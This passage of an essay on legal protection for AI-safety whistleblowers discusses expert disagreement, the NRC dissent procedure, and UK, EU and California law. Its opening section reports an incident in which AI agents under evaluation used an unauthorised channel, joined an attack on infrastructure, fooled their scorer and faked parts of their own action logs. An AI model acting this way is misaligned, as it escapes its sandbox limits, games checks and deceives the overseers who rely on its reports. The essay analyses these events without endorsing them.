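The break-in at Hugging Face happened during an OpenAI test of its models' hacking skills, not an experiment on deception. The agents being tested were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised channel and about 700 joined the attack. Agents with impossible tasks worked together to fool the program that scored them, and some recognised in their written reasoning that the attack went beyond their assignment. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had faked parts of the record of their own actions, though only on a small scale.

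This weakens the objection that such behaviour appears only when researchers write a story that invites it, because nobody wrote a story here. But the incident doesn't show that models conceal long-term aims from their developers. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote in a summary under the same title that agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". His representative example of the most severe cases was an agent that proposed a malicious code change with a misleading description. The most common reason agents gave for joining the attack was to learn how the scoring worked so that they could cheat.

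The evidence also has gaps. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools it calls "often-unreliable" to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI chose the period investigated and could remove non-public information, although METR says none of the unexplained removals affected its conclusions.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) contains evidence for both sides of the dispute over warning C. It attributes the behaviour to four patterns of misalignment: cheating for reward, persistence at seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed during the incident. When OpenAI later ran its models with the ordinary ChatGPT set-up, their tendency to break into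 infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. The sceptical colleagues would cite this drop as evidence that the behaviour was an artefact.

The employee would say that a hundredfold reduction does not reassure her if the company also runs its models without the ordinary set-up, as OpenAI did. She could add that OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot". An internal team had noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July did not know how significant this was. Like her, someone who had warned about those messages in May would have had real evidence of odd behaviour that might have had an innocent explanation.

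Experts still disagreed afterwards. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, disputes OpenAI's view that its problem is "mostly prosaic". If informed people still disagree after seeing detailed records of a real incident, a court that requires scientific consensus for protection would exclude almost everyone who warns early.

California's SB 53 adds a smaller difficulty, because its list of critical safety incidents leaves out deception in a test designed to provoke it. The company therefore need not report results like those in warning C as an incident, and the employee has to rely on the danger provision instead. The exclusion is reasonable for company reports, because a duty to report these results would give laboratories a reason to stop running such tests. But her employer may cite the exclusion as proof that provoked deception is harmless.

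### Combining the experts' estimates

An agency that receives warning C, or a legislature deciding whether to protect such warnings, might try to reduce the disagreement to one probability. Suppose the feared disaster would kill 10,000 people, and half the experts put its annual chance at 2% while the other half put it at 0.001%. For a false alarm costing $10 million, the break-even probability was about 0.1%.

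The arithmetic mean is (2% + 0.001%) ÷ 2, or about 1%. The geometric mean, the square root of the two numbers' product, is about 0.045%. The warning is therefore at about ten times the line by one method and less than half of it by the other, even though the two estimates are the same in both cases.

The two methods also differ in how large a minority can carry the result:

| Share of experts who say 2% (the rest say 0.001%) | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
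|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.10% | 0.0015% |
| 20% | 0.40% | 0.0046% |
| 50% | 1.0% | 0.045% |
| 61% | 1.2% | 0.10% |

One worried expert in twenty is enough to reach the threshold with the arithmetic mean, while the geometric mean requires about three in five.

The arithmetic mean is the better choice if the two camps hold rival theories that are equally likely to be right. A one-in-two chance that the danger is 2% is enough to make the overall chance about 1%. The geometric mean makes more sense if every expert is estimating the same quantity and tends to be wrong by some factor, because it stops a few very high guesses from dominating. However, a single estimate of zero makes the whole result zero. Warning C looks more like a clash of theories, because either the model responds to signs of observation or the test produced the pattern. That favours the arithmetic mean, but using it gives an employee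 an incentive to find one alarmed expert.

A court hearing a retaliation claim has to decide whether the employee and others who put the risk at 2% have reasons that a disinterested observer could accept. It does not need to combine their estimate with those of experts who disagree. The benzene standard, "a body of reputable scientific thought", would suit this. One expert in twenty might meet it with good data, even if half a department might not because they were all relying on the same weak test.

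### How far apart experts really are

Researchers have asked experts about AI disasters in general, though not about a particular model. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, was 5% or 10% depending on the wording. When the question was limited to the next hundred years, the median was 5%, but the mean was 14.4% because a minority gave very high answers. Only about 15% of those contacted replied, and researchers who worry about the subject may have been more willing to respond.

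In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether discussion would narrow the gap. It brought together eleven people who were worried about AI, mostly specialists, and eleven sceptics, mostly forecasters with strong records. After they had exchanged arguments for eight weeks, the worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Both estimates had moved only slightly.

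Spread evenly over the 77 years to 2100, those figures come to roughly 0.29% and 0.0016% a year. Their arithmetic mean is about 0.15% and their geometric mean about 0.02%. The real disagreement is narrower than the invented one, but it also falls on both sides of the 0.1% threshold. That threshold was calculated for 10,000 deaths, and the one for extinction would be far lower, so the comparison doesn't show whether a warning of extinction deserves protection. The organisers also chose the participants because they disagreed, and both exercises came before the events of 2026. The exercises do show that well-informed people can still disagree very widely after a long and careful argument.

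### Reviewing dissent without first deciding who is right

At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, an employee who disagrees with the agency's position on a technical question and cannot settle the matter informally can file a Differing Professional Opinion. She explains in writing what the position is, why she thinks it is wrong and what the consequences might be. The agency then appoints a small panel of people who were not involved in the decision, and she can suggest one of them. The panel reviews the evidence and reports to a senior manager, who decides. If she loses, she can appeal to a higher official. Agency policy forbids retaliation whether or not the panel agrees with her.

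In 2013 Michael Peck, the agency's former senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used the procedure to argue that the plant should not run until its owner had shown that vital equipment could withstand earthquakes on nearby faults. The panel disagreed with him, and in 2014 the agency rejected his appeal. The plant kept operating, but Peck got a written answer from people who had studied his argument.

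The evidence on how well the procedure works is limited and partly discouraging. In a 2014 internal study, some employees who had used the agency's channels for dissent reported reprisals, including worse performance appraisals. These reports suggest that a rule against retaliation does not by itself make dissent safe, though they don't prove that retaliation occurred. The share of opinions that prevail is also hard to interpret as a measure of success, because a low share could mean that the panels are biased or that the agency's original decisions were usually right.

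The procedure would suit warning C well. A panel could rerun the employee's test with a control condition, remove any wording that might cue the model, and have someone score the results without knowing which runs were which. If the difference disappeared, her colleagues would be right, and the company would have lost a few days of work. If it persisted, the company would have learned something important about its model. Nobody would have to judge her honesty or competence before looking at the evidence.

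A company would have more reason than a regulator to want a particular answer, especially just before a release. If its managers chose the whole panel, an employee could reasonably expect to lose. The nuclear procedure can take months, but an AI company may release a model within weeks of testing it. A version for AI developers would need either a deadline measured in days or a rule that delays the release until the panel answers.

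## Lower thresholds for confidential reports

A mistaken warning does less damage when few people hear it, so a law can set a lower threshold for protecting confidential reports than public ones.

The break-even probability depends on who receives the warning. Suppose a mistaken report to a manager costs $100,000 and a mistaken news story costs $100 million. If the other values stay the same as before, the break-even probability for 10,000 deaths is about 0.001% for the report and 1% for the story. Warning A, at 0.5%, would deserve protection when the engineer tells her manager but not when she tells a journalist. This assumes that both disclosures are equally likely to avert the harm, but telling a manager who has a release date to meet may be less likely to avert it.

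Britain, the European Union and California have all varied the bar in this way, to different degrees:

| Law | Telling the employer | Telling a regulator | Telling the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Employment Rights Act 1996 | Reasonable belief that the information tends to show a listed wrong | Also a reasonable belief that the information is substantially true | Also no personal gain, a reasonable decision to go public, and either an exceptionally serious failure or one of three other conditions |
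| EU Whistleblower Directive | Reasonable grounds to believe in a breach | The same | Also an ignored report, an imminent or manifest danger, or official channels that look unsafe or useless |
| California SB 53 | Good faith to use the anonymous channel, reasonable cause for protection | Reasonable cause | No protection |

### The British steps

Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, a worker can go to a regulator only if ministers have prescribed that regulator for the kind of problem she is reporting. She must also reasonably believe that her information, and any allegation in it, is "substantially true". For a forecast, this test presumably applies to the claim she makes, which in warning A is the 0.5% estimate, not a claim that the attack will happen.

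She can ordinarily go to the press only if she reasonably expects her employer to punish her for telling it or the regulator, if there is no prescribed regulator and she reasonably thinks the employer is likely to hide or destroy the evidence, or if she has already reported substantially the same information to her employer or the regulator. The tribunal then asks whether going public was reasonable, considering who received the information, how serious the failure was, whether she broke a duty of confidentiality to a third party, and what the employer or regulator had done about any earlier report.

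A separate route covers a failure of "an exceptionally serious nature". It drops the three conditions, so a worker can go to a journalist without having tried anyone else, as long as that choice is reasonable. It does not lower the required likelihood. The Act defines the failure as one of the listed wrongs, and a danger that has not yet arisen is on the list only if it is "likely", which under *Kraus* means more probable than not.

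The same test for "likely" applies even when she tells her own manager. If the wrong in warning A is the attack itself, an e-mail to her supervisor gets no more protection than an interview with a newspaper. The steps help her only if a tribunal accepts that the released model is endangering people now. In that case, 10,000 possible deaths would give her a good claim to the exceptional route. The government's current consultation on the list of wrongs would be a good opportunity to lower the likelihood required for confidential reports.

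The Act also voids any agreement that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure. This would have answered one of the "Right to Warn" signatories' complaints, but only for disclosures that already qualify for protection.

### The European rule on going public

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields. It has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. Workers may report inside the company or to an authority, in either order. Member states must encourage them to try the company first if it can deal with the breach and they see no risk of retaliation. During negotiations, the Council of the EU (2019) justified this preference on the grounds that internal reports help to resolve risks early and prevent unjustified damage to reputations.

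A worker who goes public qualifies for protection if she has already reported to an authority and seen no appropriate action within the deadline, usually three months. She also qualifies if she has reasonable grounds to think that an authority would do little, perhaps because it is colluding with the company, or that telling it would expose her to retaliation. The same is true if she reasonably believes that the breach "may constitute an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest", for instance because there is "a risk of irreversible damage".

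That last ground seems generous to warnings about AI, because the breach need only be one that "may" pose a danger, the danger can be manifest rather than imminent, and the examples include a risk of irreversible damage, which people fear from a released pathogen or an escaped model. But the danger must come from a breach, and the Directive covers breaches that have occurred or are "very likely to occur". A worker who reports a breach that has not yet happened must therefore meet a stricter standard than the British "likely".

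The Directive applies this likelihood test to the breach, not the harm, which makes a large difference to warning A. The AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to address risks of large-scale harm, including biological incidents, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). An engineer with a European contract could report that her company had neglected the biological risk. The breach would already have happened, so the 0.5% chance of an attack would not count against her. Koivula and Koch give a similar example in a guide to the Directive, in which an employee reports that a model with systemic risk has inadequate cybersecurity.

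She would have difficulty claiming protection if the company had done everything the AI Act required and a 0.5% risk remained. The Directive also counts conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule as a breach, which would help her if the company complied only on paper. But a court would probably not accept that every remaining risk defeats the Act's purpose.

Warning B is less likely to be protected. The training run has not started, so any breach would be in the future, and the law covers future breaches only if they are very likely. Koivula and Koch also think it unclear whether the law covers risks that arise only from a company's internal use of a model, such as the risk of a model escaping during training.

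National law also matters because the Directive takes effect through each member state's statute. Koivula and Koch report that many states have made public disclosure a last resort, and that the Commission found faults in several national laws in 2024. When they wrote, Ireland had not named a regulator to receive reports about AI. The Directive also protects only people whose working relationship is governed by EU law, so it excludes most staff of the American companies that train the largest models.

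### California's anonymous channel

SB 53 requires large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million a year, to let covered employees report dangers anonymously inside the company. Under the text published by FindLaw, a covered employee can use this channel if she believes "in good faith" that the company's activities present a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. The company must update her every month on its investigation. Each quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any officer or director whom the report accuses.

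The ban on retaliation has a stricter condition, "reasonable cause to believe". As LawAI points out, an employee can therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under that ban if the company works out who she is and dismisses her. LawAI expects that companies will often be able to identify the author, particularly if they open the channel only to covered employees, and nothing in the act expressly forbids them to try. For example, anonymity offers little protection to someone who reports on an experiment that only three people worked on.

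An employee with solid test results will usually have reasonable cause as well as good faith. The difference between the two standards matters most to someone whose evidence is thin or whose colleagues dispute it, as in warnings B and C. An internal channel should be the best place for such a report, because the company can check it quietly and at little cost. If the company punishes people for using its internal process, an employee's lawyer could argue that the process is not "reasonable", as the act requires. No court has yet decided this.

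The good-faith standard helps less with warning A. It lets the employee have weaker reasons for her belief, but she must still believe there is a "specific and substantial danger", and a court that follows *Chambers* may not count a 0.5% chance as one.

California could close the gap by protecting any good-faith report through the internal channel and keeping "reasonable cause" for reports to officials. The main objection is that employees could raise a dire concern to forestall dismissal. SB 53 strengthens this objection by requiring clear and convincing evidence that the company would have dismissed the employee anyway. A legislature might accept this risk for reports that stay inside the company, because employees with uncertain evidence would otherwise keep it to themselves.

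SB 53 does not explicitly protect public disclosure, even when a danger is imminent. Ganz and Koch advise American drafters not to add such protection, calling it "unprecedented in the US". "Unprecedented" is too strong, because police chief Teresa Chambers won protection in 2010 for a statement she had made to the *Washington Post*. The federal statute for civil servants did not require her to try a confidential channel first. Their advice makes more sense for private companies, whose staff, unlike a police chief, know trade secrets.

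### Protection by subject, for nuclear and railway workers

Congress took a different approach to two older dangerous industries, defining protected complaints by their subject without specifying how probable the harm must be.

The nuclear statute, 42 U.S.C. 5851, protects employees who tell their employer about an alleged violation of the nuclear safety laws, refuse to take part in one, or testify about one. A broad final clause also protects people who assist in other action to carry out the purposes of those laws. The Labor Department, which receives retaliation complaints, and the courts have read the statute broadly enough to protect workers who raise safety concerns with their supervisors.

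Courts have also required complaints to be specific. In *American Nuclear Resources v. U.S. Department of Labor* (1998), the Sixth Circuit required an employee's acts to implicate safety "definitively and specifically". General questions about safety are not enough. In 1995, the Eleventh Circuit had protected a carpenter who repeatedly challenged the procedures for handling contaminated tools.

"Specifically" requires less here than "specific" did in *Chambers*, where the word came to include likelihood and timing. The carpenter had to identify what was wrong but did not have to show how often contaminated tools make people ill. Warning A would pass this test, and so would warning C if the employee reported her counts and the design of her experiment. Warning B would pass if she named a missing safeguard. A vague complaint, like that of the Senate committee's environmental employee, would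 fail.

The railway provision that Bullock and Arnold cite, which covers good-faith reports of a hazardous condition, does not mention probability either. A track inspector who finds a cracked rail does not have to estimate the chance of a derailment. An employer could still argue that a danger is too remote to be "hazardous", but the word concerns the state of the rail more than the likelihood of an accident.

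The same railway statute also protects workers who refuse to work in hazardous conditions, but only if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Congress applied its strictest timing test to refusals, which can stop a train, and left it out for reports, which lead to an inspection. SB 53 and the pending federal AI bill each use a single danger test. An AI law could follow the railway model by protecting confidential reports whether or not the danger is imminent, and requiring imminence when an employee shuts down a training run or gives a model's secrets to the press.

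Copying either statute for AI would be difficult. Nuclear plants and railways have regulators with detailed rules and inspectors, and decades of accidents have produced broad agreement about what counts as a safety problem. "AI safety" has no settled meaning and could cover a biological weapon, a biased hiring tool or an offensive joke. A subject-based AI law would need to list the risks it covers, and the large-scale risks in the European AI Act would be a reasonable start. SB 53's list would also work if the legislature removed the casualty threshold and the requirement that the harm come from a single incident.

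### What the recipients can do

Protecting people who report to an official does little for the public if the official cannot act on the report. Of the new recipients, the European Union's AI Office is the best able to act. It opened a reporting tool for AI workers in November 2025, and AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) quotes its invitation to report breaches of the AI Act or "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust". The invitation covers dangers that involve no breach, but the Directive protects only people who report breaches. As in California, the law can leave an employee unprotected for sending a report that officials invited.

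AIWI, a non-profit that supports AI whistleblowers and had some input into the channel's policies, says three dedicated staff receive the reports and need the sender's consent before sharing her identity. A secure inbox lets her answer follow-up questions without giving her name, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). The office commits to reporting back within three months, or six in exceptional cases, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

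The office can also investigate. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, some of them about the safety and security of general-purpose models. If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate a model itself. An official who receives warning A could therefore test whether the model helps with biological weapons, which is the testable part of the warning. Staffing limits this work. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit had 36 people in July, although the office can also consult a panel of 60 independent experts.

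Employees in California can use the European tool, but SB 53's danger provision does not protect those reports because it does not list the AI Office as a recipient. An engineer in San Francisco would probably have no protection for warning the AI Office, which can test the model, although she would be protected if she warned officials who may be unable to test it. AIWI suggests that she might qualify for protection through the Securities and Exchange Commission if her information also showed that the company had misled shareholders.

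LawAI finds that the California Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger involves no legal violation, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks either. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives companies' incident reports, but it is not among the recipients for employees' warnings of catastrophic risk, and it lacks clear power to make a company change anything. The Attorney General's whistleblower hotline refers calls to other agencies, which does not help if no agency has the power to act. SB 53 also does not require officials to keep the employee's identity confidential.

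Officials could still respond to a report by warning the police, questioning the company or asking the legislature for new powers. But an employee who can choose what to report should include any breach she can find, such as a misleading public statement about the model's risks, because the Attorney General can take enforcement action over a breach.

In September 2026 New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, invited people with inside knowledge of AI companies to report "unsafe or illegal" practices through a confidential portal. Her alert named no company, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). The enforcement powers she cited all concern illegality. A legal summary on Mondaq lists the state's data-security statute, the federal computer-hacking law and, from 1 January 2027, the RAISE Act, which will require large developers to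 publish their safety measures and report incidents. None of these laws forbids a company from releasing a dangerous model if it is open about the danger. New York's general whistleblower statute does not require a breach of the law, so workers have a better legal position there than in Europe, although the official who receives their reports has less power than European officials do.

### Too many weak reports

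The main argument against a low bar for confidential reports is that they would arrive faster than anyone could read them. The number of reports can grow quickly. Complaints to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions, rose by 54% in 2025 to nearly 3,500, partly because AI chatbots were directing people to the office, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*. The office has about 75 staff and opened 492 inquiries, 19% more than in the previous year. The number of inquiries per 100 complaints fell from about 18 to about 14.

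The comparison is loose because anyone with a grievance against an EU institution can write to the Ombudsman, whereas relatively few people have inside knowledge of a frontier AI company. Opening an inquiry also does not mean upholding the complaint, so the figures do not show how many complaints had merit. Still, the AI Office's three dedicated staff would struggle with a tenth of that growth in the complexity of reports, let alone in their number. If each report took one person a full working day, they could assess about 660 a year. It is also hard to confirm that someone using an anonymous portal works where she claims to, although follow-up questions can expose many impostors.

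The Directive protects an employee regardless of how much attention her report receives, which helps authorities deal with overload. Member states may let authorities close reports of clearly minor breaches, and the people who sent them remain protected. They may also let authorities close repetitive reports that add nothing new, and deal with serious breaches first when many reports arrive. People who knowingly report false information face penalties.

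American law tends to use the definition of a protected disclosure both to screen reports for officials and to decide who is protected from dismissal. A court that reads "specific" strictly is deciding whether a company may dismiss someone, usually years after officials have read or ignored her report, though the court may think it is sparing them a flood of speculation. An agency can give a weak report low priority without the sender losing her job. Under a low threshold, the agency still needs time to find the few good reports, and for that Ganz and Koch want receiving agencies to have technical expertise in AI.

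They also want agencies to publish how many reports they receive and the outcomes of those reports. How agencies count outcomes will matter a great deal for warnings of improbable disasters. If officials record whether the attack in warning A took place, they will almost certainly mark her report as unfounded, and a few years of such statistics would look like proof that the threshold was too low. Recording whether the model gave dangerous help would instead show whether employees are good at spotting hazards, which a legislature would need to know before changing the threshold.
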